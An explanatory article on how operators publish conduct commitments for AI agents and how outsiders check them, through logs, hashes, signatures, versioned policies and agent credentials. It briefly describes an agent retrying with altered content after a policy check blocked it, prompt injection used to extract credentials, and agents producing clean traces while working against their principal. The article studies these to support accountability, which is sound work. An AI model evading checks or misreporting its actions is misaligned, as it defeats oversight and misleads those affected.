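# How institutions publish conduct commitments for their AI agents, and how outsiders check them

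## What an outsider needs to know about an agent, and the tools for proving it

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending email, querying databases, making payments and calling other programs, with little human direction at each step. An agent's operator is the company or public body that runs it and answers for it. Some operators now publish conduct commitments, which are statements of what their agents will and will not do. People affected by an agent's actions often have no contract with the operator and cannot see into its systems, so a commitment is of little use to them unless they can check it. Engineers are developing credentials that show whose agent is acting, signed evidence about the software behind it, and logs that nobody can edit undetected. Much of this exists only as draft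 standards from 2026.

### One email

A teaching case in Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) illustrates most of the difficulties. A firm runs an agent that is allowed to read one folder of documents, summarize it and email documents. The firm states, say on its website, that "a person approves every external email". On 6 March 2026 the agent emails an attachment to press@example.net, an address outside the firm, after its chat window records a confirmation from a user. Zhao invented the records, and no agent ran. In an earlier version, from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the recipient reports the next day that the email disclosed information it should not have.

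The person who opens that mailbox starts with an email, an attachment and a sentence on a website. To judge the firm fairly, they also need answers to seven questions, and a weak answer to an early question makes the later answers less reliable.

1. What did the firm promise? "Approves" could mean a look at each message or one approval for a batch of fifty, and the wording on the site in March may differ from the wording today.
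2. Whose agent is this? The sender's name in an email is text that anyone can type.
3. What software ran? The firm may have described one model with one approval step and deployed another.
4. What did the agent do? The email that arrived is only the visible end. In one variant that Nian and colleagues discuss, a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt, the agent retried with changed content, and a person approved the second try.
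5. Is anything missing from the record? A log of three emails looks the same whether the agent sent three or four.
6. Did the act match the promise? Someone has to compare the wording with the record, and the record may not settle it.
7. What follows if it did not? A proven breach that costs the firm nothing leaves the recipient roughly where they started.

Nian and colleagues ask a shorter set of questions (what happened, whether the system complied with policy, who or what was responsible) and argue that nobody can answer them confidently for most deployed agent systems. Their auditor at least has a written policy and some access to the logs. The recipient of a stray email has neither, so the recipient's list has to begin with more basic questions. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes the same need for people whose own agents act for them. They want to know what happened, prove it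 to third parties, and verify that the agent stayed within its authorized bounds. The recipient wants all of this for somebody else's agent, but can't inspect the machine it runs on.

### Where the idea comes from

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethics principles. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) objected that these principles were not binding and that outsiders had poor means of checking whether developers followed them. They compared this with air travel, where passengers' trust depends on safety technologies, laws and institutions much more than on the manufacturer's publicity.

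"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) calls on AI developers to make verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and argument. This standard is deliberately much looser than mathematical proof. The paper sorts the mechanisms that support such claims into institutional ones (such as outside audits and bounties for people who find flaws), software ones and hardware ones. One of the software mechanisms is the audit trail, a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation and a forerunner of today's agent logs. The paper cites the flight data recorder as a precedent. AI had no standard for audit trails at the time, so the paper asks standards bodies to write requirements for safety-critical uses. It also concedes that some important claims can't be verified, and that being able to verify claims won't be enough unless governments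 and standards organizations align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Brundage and colleagues had developers in view, and mostly claims about the systems those developers build. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, moved the question to agents in use. Visibility, in their sense, is information about where, why and how people use AI agents, and about who does so. They assessed three ways to get it:

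- An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output, such as a header in its request to a website, which shows that some agent is involved or which one.
- Real-time monitoring means automated checks on behaviour as it happens. It need not store anything, just as a filter can delete a harmful message without anyone keeping the chat.
- Activity logs preserve certain inputs and outputs for later investigation.

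In the email case, the recipient could have learned from an identifier that an agent was writing, and monitoring might have stopped the message. By the next morning, only a log would still be useful.

Chan and colleagues acknowledged drawbacks. When agents handle people's affairs, detailed information about the agents is nearly detailed information about those people. An agent can also avoid an identifier by using a website as a human would, and people who can see a harm may still have no power to stop it. A year later, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) pointed out that developers can design agents to record their own activities automatically and in detail, which is impossible with human agents. Visibility nonetheless remained limited, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. How far an outsider can rely on an automatic record also depends heavily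 on who produces it.

### Who writes which record

The agent in the case is a language model plus a harness, the software that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the log. The firm is the operator. The recipient is whoever reads the press mailbox, though the term also covers organisations and other agents that an action reaches. An auditor is anyone who checks the evidence against the promise, whether the firm, a customer or a regulator appoints them. Four records of the email may exist.

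| Record | Who writes it | Who holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent's harness | The firm | What the agent sent and to whom, and any confirmation in the chat window |
| Grant log | The authorization server, which issues permissions (grants) to the agent | The firm's identity team | Whether a person gave permission for this email beforehand |
| Delivery log | The mail gateway, which every external email must pass | The firm's IT department | That a message with this attachment went to this address at this time |
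| The email itself | The firm's mail system | The recipient | What arrived |

Three of the four are inside the firm. Zhao treats the authorization server and the gateway as independent of the agent, because other teams run them and the agent's own team cannot alter their records. That assumption is sensible if the worry is a misbehaving agent or a careless project team, but it gives much less comfort to a stranger who distrusts the whole firm, since the same management controls all three teams. Zhang, who designed a tamper-evident log for agents on personal computers, acknowledges the underlying limit. The design does not defend against someone with full control of the machine, who can stop the logging program, edit the stored data and rebuild the log so that it looks intact.

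If the firm rents its model from a vendor, the vendor could hold another record, because its machines handle everything that goes into the model and comes out of it. But Chan and colleagues point out that some providers offer business customers a service that keeps no logs, for good reasons of confidentiality. The vendor may therefore have agreed to keep no record, even though it has the fullest view of any outside party.

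### Three tools from cryptography

The methods in later sections all rely on three established tools: the hash function, the digital signature and the certificate. But agent systems rarely use them on their records. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated one. With the common hash function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash serves as a fingerprint of the file. The mail gateway in the case computes the hash of every attachment it delivers. The recipient can hash the attachment that arrived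 and compare the two hashes, so the log doesn't have to contain the document. A bare hash doesn't protect against someone who can swap both the file and the hash stored beside it.

A digital signature solves that problem. The signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. In a toy version of RSA, one of the standard schemes, suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the message is 4. To sign, the signer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 16, with the message as its signature. To check it, the reader raises 16 to the 3rd power and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash of the message as it arrived. If someone had changed the message on the way, its hash would be different and the check would fail. Anyone can work out the private key from the public one when the number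 is as small as 33, but real keys are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows how to do this for them in a useful amount of time.

Email already works this way. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Kucherawy, 2011) specifies how the domain that sends a message can sign it and so claim "some responsibility" for it. The recipient's mail system gets the public key from that domain and checks the signature. If the firm's mail system signs its mail, the recipient has evidence from the first day that the firm's domain took responsibility for the message. The signature doesn't show whether a person or an agent composed the message, because DKIM separates the identity of the signer from that of the purported author.

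The harder problem is finding out whose public key it is, because anyone can generate a key pair and announce it as the firm's. DKIM addresses this by fetching the key from the domain itself. This ties the key to whoever controls the domain, but that may be a fraudster who registered the firm's name with one letter changed. A thief who copies the firm's private key can also pass the check. As Allman put it in an earlier version of the specification, the check confirms that a party in possession of the private key attested to the message.

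A certificate is a short statement, signed by a third party, that vouches for a key, such as "this public key belongs to this domain until 1 June 2027". The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation that checks such links before it signs. To check the signature, the reader also needs the authority's public key. In practice, this chain of checks ends at a list of authorities that browser and operating-system makers ship with their products. Chan and colleagues expected that agent identifiers might need similar certifiers, and drew inspiration from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues website certificates free and automatically. Such a certificate would connect a name to a key, but it would not be evidence that the owner of the name keeps promises.

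### Made, unaltered, true

Suppose the firm sends the recipient a log entry, signed with the firm's key, recording that a user named Alvarez confirmed the email. If the signature is valid, it shows that the holder of the key signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that Alvarez confirmed the email, because signing software will sign any text it is given, whether or not the text is true.

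*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for signed claims, states that verification "does not imply evaluation of the truth of claims". It uses "validation" for the step in which the reader weighs the issuer and the claims and decides whether to rely on them. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) adds that a signature may still verify after people have found the signed information to be unreliable.

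Even if a signed statement is false, the signature ties it to the signer. Birkholz and colleagues describe an architecture in which issuers register signed statements in an append-only log. They liken registration to notarization and hold that it cannot prevent issuers from being dishonest but does make them accountable. If the gateway's log later contradicts the Alvarez entry, the firm cannot easily disown the entry or produce a different one.

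Checking whether a record is true therefore means comparing it with other records, mostly ones whose writers had no reason to tell the same lie. If the agent log, the grant log and the delivery log agree that an approval happened, it is much more likely to have happened than if the agent log is the only evidence. Brundage and colleagues asked only that a verifiable claim be shown to be likely. Comparison still can't establish some things, including, according to Zhao, what Alvarez understood or intended when the confirmation was entered.

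A promise on a firm's website is less well protected than a signed log entry. The site's certificate lets visitors confirm that the page came from the firm's domain and arrived intact, but it gives them no proof they can show anyone else later. If the firm rewrites the promise, a reader has at best a screenshot of the original, which anyone could have faked.

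## Publishing the commitments at a stable address

A promise on a website helps in a dispute only if people can still find the wording that applied on the day in question. The recipient of the stray email needs to know who wrote the text, where it was published, which version was in force on 6 March, and whether anyone outside the firm kept a copy. Some organisations now handle these matters carefully, but many developers of agents have published very little about how their agents behave.

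### How much there is to read

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Perplexity's Comet browser and Microsoft Copilot Studio. For each agent, they tried to fill in 45 fields from public documents and correspondence with the developer. Eight fields per agent concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and they found nothing for 135 of these 240 fields.

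Enterprise agents, which businesses set up to automate their own work, had the largest gaps, with 66% of these fields empty, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat assistants. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, while the products of Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

An empty field means only that the researchers found no public information, and they didn't test any of the agents. They did give the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter responded, and only four made substantive comments. The count is probably close to correct, since a developer with a safety document could easily have pointed to it.

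Developers cite a general safety framework for half of the agents. But a document like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the dangers of very capable models and doesn't cover details such as whether a person approves an agent's outgoing email. Only four of the 30 products have a system card (a developer's report on risks and tests) for the agent itself. Leon Staufer complained in Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by writing about the underlying language model and disclose little or nothing about the agent.

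A stranger would perhaps first want to know whether an agent discloses that it is an AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default on disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents. Enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent. Staufer and colleagues also point out that neither the platform nor its business customer can fully see what the other contributes to the finished agent. If the firm in the email case built its agent on such a platform, the platform's documents are therefore a poor substitute for a promise from the firm. The Index covers products, so it does not count how many deploying firms have made such a promise.

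### AE Studio's five promises

AE Studio is a Los Angeles company of about 150 people that builds AI systems for clients and does research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. It has published an unusually complete set of commitments for a company of its size. They appear in AE Studio's *If you're an agent reading this, welcome*, a page on its website for AI agents that visit on somebody's behalf. The company makes five promises there:

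- It will not fine-tune (further train) deployed products in ways that suppress "introspective or welfare-relevant signals", which roughly means a model's reports about its own states.
- It will not hide instructions that tell visiting agents to prefer AE Studio, ignore their users or treat marketing copy as verified fact.
- Agents that it builds and deploys identify themselves as AI when asked directly.
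- It will not offer services designed to bypass the safety measures of other AI systems.
- It keeps the page under version control, logs changes to the commitments with the reasons, reviews the page at least once a year and "will not silently walk back a commitment".

The third promise is the most useful one to a person who receives an email, but it is quite narrow, because an agent may keep quiet about being an agent if nobody asks. Linear, a project-management software company, sets a stricter standard in its *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)*, under which an agent should always disclose that it is an agent. But the guidelines are design advice for anyone who builds agents. Linear expects to keep adding to them, and the page shows no version number or list of changes. AE Studio's weaker promise is easier to hold the company to, because it covers the company's own agents and AE Studio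 undertook to log any change.

AE Studio publishes its commitments on a page for human readers, records edits to them in a changelog, and summarises the site for language models in llms.txt, a plain-text file that follows an informal web convention. An outsider could track changes by comparing dated copies of these files. The copy of llms.txt from 12 May 2026 has no section on commitments. On 21 June, the changelog, *What changed and why*, had a single entry, which records that AE Studio published the five commitments and added a summary of them to llms.txt. AE Studio therefore probably published the commitments between those two dates.

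A copy of the page from autumn 2026 has the same five promises as the changelog's list, but in somewhat longer wording. For example, the promise about identifying as AI adds a sentence ruling out building systems designed to deceive users about their nature. The changelog may have abridged the original, so the difference isn't evidence of an unlogged change.

Outside its five numbered commitments, the autumn page also says AE Studio will make "continuity records" available where this is technically possible and consistent with consent, privacy and law. These records describe, among other things, an agent's interaction with the company and its memory state. The June changelog entry doesn't mention them. AE Studio's own rule requires a dated entry, with reasons, for every commitment added, removed or reworded, so if it added this commitment after June, there should be a later entry. A changelog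 from June can't show whether there is one. To catch an unlogged change, an outsider has to save the page and the changelog on the same day, and do so repeatedly.

It is also somewhat unclear which of AE Studio's texts counts. In the May version of llms.txt, AE Studio called the file's wording canonical but told agents to trust the web page wherever the two disagreed. On the autumn page, it sends agents back to llms.txt for the canonical phrasing. This hardly matters for a company profile, but with a promise, a person who reads the page and a program that reads the file could hold the company to different words. A sentence stating which text prevails for commitments would fix this.

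AE Studio keeps the page under version control, using software that saves earlier versions of a file and the date of each change. This is a good way for an honest company to keep its history in order, but the owner of a repository can usually rewrite its history. The changelog has the same weakness, since the company that made the commitments also writes the record of changes to them.

### Long documents about models

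OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a longer public history. OpenAI presented a first draft in *Introducing the Model Spec* and said it expected the text to change. With a later version, it dedicated the text to the public domain and put the source on GitHub, a site where developers share and track files. It also said it would stop writing a blog post for every update, and named a fixed web address where readers can always find the latest version.

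OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a broad group from different departments approves the final updates. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026.

| Date of update | Main changes |
|---|---|
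| 12 September 2025 | Principles for agents that act in the world; a new top level of authority, called Root, for rules that nobody can override in a conversation |
| 27 October 2025 | More guidance on mental health and emotional reliance; a clarification of when a model may treat the output of a tool as having authority |
| 18 December 2025 | A new section of principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
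| 18 August 2026 | Clarifications about teenagers' interactions with the assistant and about false premises; a new section on capabilities and limits; removal of outdated guidance |

The September 2025 update did the most for people affected by agents. Under its principles, an agent should stay within a scope of actions and costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also prefer reversible steps, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones.

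The notes for August 2026 end with "a few other small changes and copy edits". To find out what those were, a reader has to compare the two versions. This is worth doing with any commitment, because the firm in the email case, for example, could change "every external email" to "external emails" and describe that as a copy edit too.

Most of the Model Spec is weaker than a promise. OpenAI describes it partly as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of how its models behave now, and acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow it. Training may lag behind updates to the spec and can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. It also can't cover every situation, and models may apply what they learned to new ones in unintended ways. So one bad answer doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise.

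A few passages commit OpenAI itself. In one, the company says that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (standing instructions that apply across a conversation) to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. In another, it says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

Suppose the firm rents an OpenAI model for its email agent. The firm can override many of the Model Spec's defaults, and the Spec covers only the model, not the harness, approval step or mail system around it. The recipient can therefore learn something about the firm's supplier from the Spec, but little about the firm. The same is true of the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. A business that builds an agent on Claude still has to state who approves the email.

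Public bodies, by contrast, use shared registers. The UK publishes records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the Netherlands has a national Algorithm Register, and US federal agencies publish inventories of their uses of AI. A citizen can look in one known place instead of searching for each office's page. Register entries mostly describe systems, but an entry can also include a statement such as "a caseworker reviews every decision", which works as a conduct commitment. The weakness is that visitors can't tell from the register when an office has left a system out.

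### Files that programs can find and read

A program can find a policy more easily if it can work out the address from the domain name alone. By internet convention, websites reserve a folder called `/.well-known/` for files with fixed names and meanings. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents from different organisations use to pass tasks to each other, uses this folder for its agent card, a file named `agent-card.json`.

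Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a guide from a company that checks the technical quality of websites, lists what a card must contain: the agent's name, a description, a version, its technical capabilities, the formats it accepts and returns, its skills, and at least one address where other programs can reach it. Lumar's sample card describes a "Recipe Agent", version 1.0.0, which finds recipes by ingredient.

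None of the required fields in an A2A agent card covers conduct, and signing the card is optional. Lumar reports that agent platforms from Microsoft, Amazon and Google support the cards and that more than 150 organisations back the protocol, but it knows of no verifiably identified publisher of a card on the open web. Six of the 30 agents in the Index support A2A, and all six are enterprise platforms.

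Under Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)*, an operator puts conduct commitments in a separate file, the alignment card, and adds an entry to the agent card that points to it. Mnemom gives an example for a shopping assistant.

| Field | Content in the example | What it declares |
|---|---|---|
| `aap_version` | 0.1.0 | The version of the card format |
| `agent_id` | An identifier tied to a web domain | Which agent the card describes |
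| `principal` | A human, with "delegated authority" | For whom the agent acts, and on what footing |
| `values`: `declared` | Principal benefit, transparency, minimal data | What the agent should give weight to |
| `values`: `conflicts_with` | Deceptive marketing, hidden fees | Practices at odds with those values |
| `autonomy_envelope`: `bounded_actions` | Search, compare, recommend | What the agent may do on its own |
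| `autonomy_envelope`: `escalation_triggers` | A purchase above 100 | When the agent must refer the matter upward, and why |
| `autonomy_envelope`: `forbidden_actions` | Share credentials, subscribe to services | What the agent must never do |
| `audit_commitment` | A named trace format, 90 days' retention, "queryable" | Which record the operator keeps, and for how long |

The fields for actions and triggers are the most informative because they name events that could appear in a record. The firm in the email case could list sending email as a permitted action and add a trigger for any address outside the firm. That would turn the sentence on its website into a rule that software can apply. The rule still wouldn't specify who must approve, or whether one approval may cover a batch of fifty.

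The declared values are much vaguer. In the example they are only labels, so two firms could both declare "transparency" and mean different things by it. They also take very little effort to declare, since a single command with a list of values produces a card. Mnemom acknowledges this, calling AAP "a transparency protocol, not a trust protocol". Its software can compare a card with an agent's decision records (traces), but Mnemom warns that an agent can produce perfect traces while acting against the person it serves. The protocol is at version 0.1.8, and its specification follows the style of an internet standard but comes from the project itself.

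The retention period is likely to get too little attention. If the firm keeps traces for 90 days, it may delete the trace of the 6 March email after 4 June. A recipient who learns of the leak in July would then have no trace to check against the promise, even though the promise is still in place. It is also unclear from the example who may query the traces while they exist.

### Fixing a text in time

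Each trace in Mnemom's format refers to an alignment card by an identifier. But an identifier is only a name, and an operator could change the card and leave the name as it was. Li (2025), in *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native*, proposes a stronger link. Before an agent joins a workflow, it discloses a signed, machine-readable policy. A hash of the policy goes onto a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold in common, and every entry in the agent's log then repeats that hash. Li presents this as a vision and a protocol blueprint, so it is no evidence that the arrangement works in practice. The technique itself is simple enough, and it doesn't depend on a blockchain. For the firm in the email case it could go like this:

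1. The firm saves the promise as a separate file, say version 3 of its agent conduct policy, in force from 1 March 2026. An ordinary web page is a bad choice, because menus and scripts change all the time and any change alters the hash. If the promise relies on definitions in another document, the firm has to include those too.
2. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the file.
3. It writes a short statement with the title, version, starting date, web address and hash of the file, together with the hash of version 2, and signs it. The older hash ties the new version to its predecessor, so the firm can't later slip another version in between without changing the signed statement.
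4. It deposits the statement and the full text with somebody else. This could be an append-only log, which returns a signed receipt, or a public web archive that records the date of each copy. The date in the firm's own statement is whatever the firm typed, so the outside date is the one that counts.
5. The agent cites the policy in every message, for instance in a footer with the version, the date, the web address and the hash. When the firm's mail system signs the whole body of the message, the signature covers this footer as well.

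Suppose the firm regrets its promise on 7 March and replaces "every external email" with "external emails that contain confidential documents". Without the five steps, a recipient who checks the website on 8 March finds only the new sentence and cannot show that it is new. If the firm has followed them, the recipient can fetch version 3 from the archive, hash it and compare the result with the hash in the footer. If the hashes match, the recipient has the text cited in the firm's message, along with outside evidence that it existed by a certain date.

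The full copy in the fourth step is important because a hash can confirm that a text is the right one, but nobody can reconstruct the text from it. If the firm deposits only the hash and then takes version 3 off its website, the recipient may have no text to check against the hash. The commitments are already public, so confidentiality is no reason to withhold the text.

Even at a stable address, a website can serve one text to people and another to programs, or different texts to different visitors. AE Studio deliberately serves static pages so that programs parse the same text the site sends to everyone. But each visitor sees only their own copy, so detecting a difference requires several parties to fetch the text independently and compare hashes.

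The other problem is that somebody has to check the policy for changes. A small program could fetch it every morning, hash it and raise an alarm when the hash changes without a new version number. A consumer group or a journalist could run one for hundreds of firms at very little cost. Staufer and colleagues archived every web source that the Index links to, so later readers can compare the current documents for 30 products with the archived copies, though only for documents that existed at the time.

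### Openly withdrawing a promise

These measures protect the record of a promise, but the operator can still withdraw it. AE Studio's pledge rules out walking back a commitment silently, so the company could drop any of its five promises without breaking the pledge if it explained why in the changelog.

The best-known case so far is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, first published in September 2023. The policy was a framework for managing potential catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models. Models that reached certain capability thresholds would require stronger safeguards, and Anthropic pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing.

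Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 according to Anthropic's policy page, dropped that pledge, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026) and Transformer (*The end of voluntary pauses*, February 2026) covered the change. In its overview of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says that the revision reflects its current understanding of AI and that the policy is designed to evolve while keeping its fundamental commitment to safety.

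The new condition removes the pledge to pause when competitors are close behind. The pledge matters most then, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing. There is a reasonable argument for pausing only with a lead. A company that stops while close rivals carry on may lose its influence over the technology without making anybody safer, and the rivals may be less careful. People who had relied on the old wording, perhaps employees who joined because of it or officials who saw less need for regulation, got a public explanation but had no say in the change.

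Because the earlier policy had been published, outsiders could at least compare the two texts and see that the pledge had been removed. An operator can offer more by limiting withdrawal in the promise itself. It could fix a term, such as "in force until 31 December 2027", or promise 90 days' notice before any weakening takes effect. It could also state that the version cited in a message continues to govern that message after a newer version replaces it. Under that last clause, version 3 would continue to govern the email of 6 March however often the firm rewrote its policy.

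## Credentials that show whose agent is acting

A dated copy of a policy can be used against the firm only if the agent that acted was the firm's. The DKIM signature on the 6 March email is strong evidence that it was. But agents also visit websites, fill in forms and call other companies' software, and most web requests carry no signature. If the firm's agent had sent the same document through an upload form on example.net, the site's operator would have needed another way to find out whose agent it was.

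### Names that anyone can type

A program that requests a web page sends a line of text, the User-Agent, which names the software. Any program can put any name there, and even an honest agent may send the name of an ordinary browser so that pages display properly.

Meunier and Major (2026) discuss two other common methods in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Operators can publish the network addresses their agents use, but an operator that rents computers from a cloud company doesn't own those addresses, and little links them to the operator. An operator can also agree on a secret with each website, but this is impractical with more than a few partners. Sending a false name takes no skill, though Meunier and Major give no figures for how often websites accept one.

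Meunier and Major propose that agents sign their requests. Both have an interest in this, since Meunier works at Cloudflare, which sells websites protection against bots, and Major works at Google, which sends its own bots to websites.

### One signed upload

The proposal builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a specification published in 2024 as RFC 9421 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. RFC 9421 explains how to sign chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth, the IETF project for which Meunier and Major are writing, settles which parts an agent must sign and where a website finds the key. If the firm used it, the upload would go like this:

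1. The firm generates a key pair. It gives the private key to the agent's harness and publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at `https://firm.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
2. The harness prepares the upload, writes the parts to be signed in a fixed textual form, and signs that text with the private key.
3. It sends the upload with three extra headers (labelled lines at the top of a web request). `Signature-Agent` gives the address `https://firm.example`, `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts, and `Signature` holds the signature.
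4. The website reads the address and fetches the directory from it, unless it has a recent copy. The connection is encrypted and authenticated, so the website knows that firm.example served the file.
5. It picks the public key that the request names, rebuilds the signed text from the request as it arrived, and checks the signature against it.
6. It checks that the signature hasn't expired, and then decides for itself how to treat the visitor.

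The firm has some choice over what the signature covers.

| Signed part | Value in the example | What it fixes | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `@authority` | example.net | The website | Yes, or else the full web address |
| `@method` | POST | The kind of request, here sending data | No |
| `@path` | /upload | The page on the website | No |
| `content-digest` | A hash of the request's contents | The document | No |
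| `signature-agent` | https://firm.example | Where the key directory is | Yes |
| `created` | 1772791200 | The time of signing, 10:00 UTC on 6 March 2026 | Yes |
| `expires` | 1772791260 | The end of validity, one minute later | Yes |
| `keyid` | A hash of the public key | Which key in the directory to use | Yes |
| `tag` | web-bot-auth | The purpose of the signature | Yes |

The optional parts are very important in a dispute. If the firm signs only the required parts, the signature shows that someone with its key addressed some request to example.net within a certain minute, but it doesn't tie the firm to the document. Meunier and Major left the contents optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and hashing would force agents to hold back data that they could otherwise send as it becomes available. That is reasonable for a search engine's crawler, but an agent that submits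 documents or orders should sign the contents.

The choice of which parts to sign also determines how much harm a copied request can do. Someone who obtains the signed headers from a badly protected server log can send them again. The website rejects the copy as expired if it arrives at 10:05, but the signature is still valid at 10:00:30. With all nine parts signed, the copier can only upload the same document to the same page again, but with only the required parts signed, they can attach the headers to a different document or to a request for any other page on the site. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which is quite long for a signature that covers only the required parts.

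A website can detect a copied signature that hasn't expired by requiring each signature to include a nonce, a random value used only once, and remembering the nonces it has already seen. Web Bot Auth doesn't require nonces. According to Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the protocol on a personal blog, Cloudflare doesn't check them and recommends that signatures expire after about a minute.

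A less obvious mistake is for a website to save time by storing every key it has ever fetched and looking them up by `keyid` alone. This would let an attacker pass as the firm. The attacker could first visit under their own address, so that the website stores their key, and then send a second request that names firm.example but is signed with that key. The website would find the key, accept the signature and record a visit from the firm. The firm could neither notice nor stop this, because the website would never contact its directory. Web Bot Auth therefore requires websites to look up keys by address and `keyid` together.

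If the directory is unreachable, a website should record the visit as unverified rather than invalid, because a failed fetch is not evidence against the visitor.

The website should keep the whole request and a copy of the directory from the day of the request, in case of a later dispute. The firm will eventually replace its keys and remove the old ones, and then nobody can check the signature against the live directory. A copy in an outside archive is better evidence, as with the firm's policy.

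### What the address tells a website

A successful check shows that someone with a key published at firm.example signed the request. The `/.well-known/` folder belongs to the domain's operator, so the signature points to that operator. If the firm also publishes its conduct policy on that domain, the website can connect the agent to the policy without relying on a third party. Web Bot Auth also allows an agent to keep its keys at another web address, but this is weaker evidence because, on a site where many users can post files, the address might belong to any of them.

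The signature may also name the agent's vendor when the website is looking for the firm using the agent. This happens if the firm rents a finished agent and the vendor signs its requests. A request can carry several signatures. In an example from Meunier and Major, Alice's agent signs a request and a remote browser service signs it again on the way. The second signature shows that the service forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the service to act for it.

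The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft related to Web Bot Auth, would let operators publish a card with an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The purpose would be the operator's own claim, like the declared values in Mnemom's alignment cards.

None of this is a finished standard. Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts in May 2025. Meunier and Major intend the current draft, dated 1 September 2026, for the IETF's standards track, but it expires in March 2027 unless someone renews it. According to Elimelech, the working group had planned to submit its main specifications for final review by 30 April 2026, and it missed that date by at least four months. Programmers have written versions of the protocol in several languages, and Cloudflare checks the signatures in its bot-management products. Cloudflare is the best-documented user, but it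 also employs one of the draft's authors, so its use is weak evidence of how widely others will adopt the protocol.

### Which of the firm's agents

Firm.example may run forty agents, and a signature that names only the domain doesn't show which of them uploaded the document. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes what an operator needs to identify each agent, called an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). AIMS is a set of recommendations for combining existing standards, with no new protocol. The paper's six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, and several of these companies sell identity or security products. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with the identity of running programs, has since adopted the draft, and the group's version replaced the original in September 2026.

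In the July 2026 text, every agent has exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the life of the agent's identity. The firm's email agent might have the identifier `spiffe://firm.example/agents/mailer`, which follows SPIFFE, an established scheme for naming programs. Permissions and audit records refer to this identifier, so if two agents shared it, an investigator couldn't tell their actions apart.

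The agent also needs a credential to prove that the identifier is its own. A credential is signed data that binds a key to the identifier. Suppose the firm's credentials last an hour. When the agent starts, an issuing service checks what it can about the program and the environment it runs in, sometimes using evidence about the software itself. It then issues the first credential, and before the hour is up it checks again and issues the next. If the firm shuts the agent down or the checks fail, the service stops issuing credentials and the last one expires within the hour. Kasselman and colleagues require an expiry time and recommend a short one, but they don't prescribe an hour.

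Many agents instead use a static API key, a long password that a program sends with each request to a service. Kasselman and colleagues call these keys an antipattern for agent identity, meaning a common solution that causes more trouble than it saves. They have several reasons:

- Anyone who has the string can use it. An agent that signs proves that it has the private key without sending it, while an agent with an API key hands over the secret every time.
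- The key doesn't identify the agent. If five agents share one key to the mail gateway, the gateway's log can't show which of them sent the email.
- It usually stays valid for months or years, so a thief has plenty of time.
- Replacing it is laborious, because someone has to find every program that uses it.

*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

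Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model have no access to the credential. A model reads documents and web pages that strangers wrote, and any of these may contain planted instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. If the model could read the key, a document in the shared folder could tell it to include the key in its next summary. Under AIMS, the model can only request an action, and the harness adds the signature without exposing the key to the model. This protects well against theft, but a planted instruction can still cause the model to request a harmful action, and a harness that doesn't check requests carefully will sign it.

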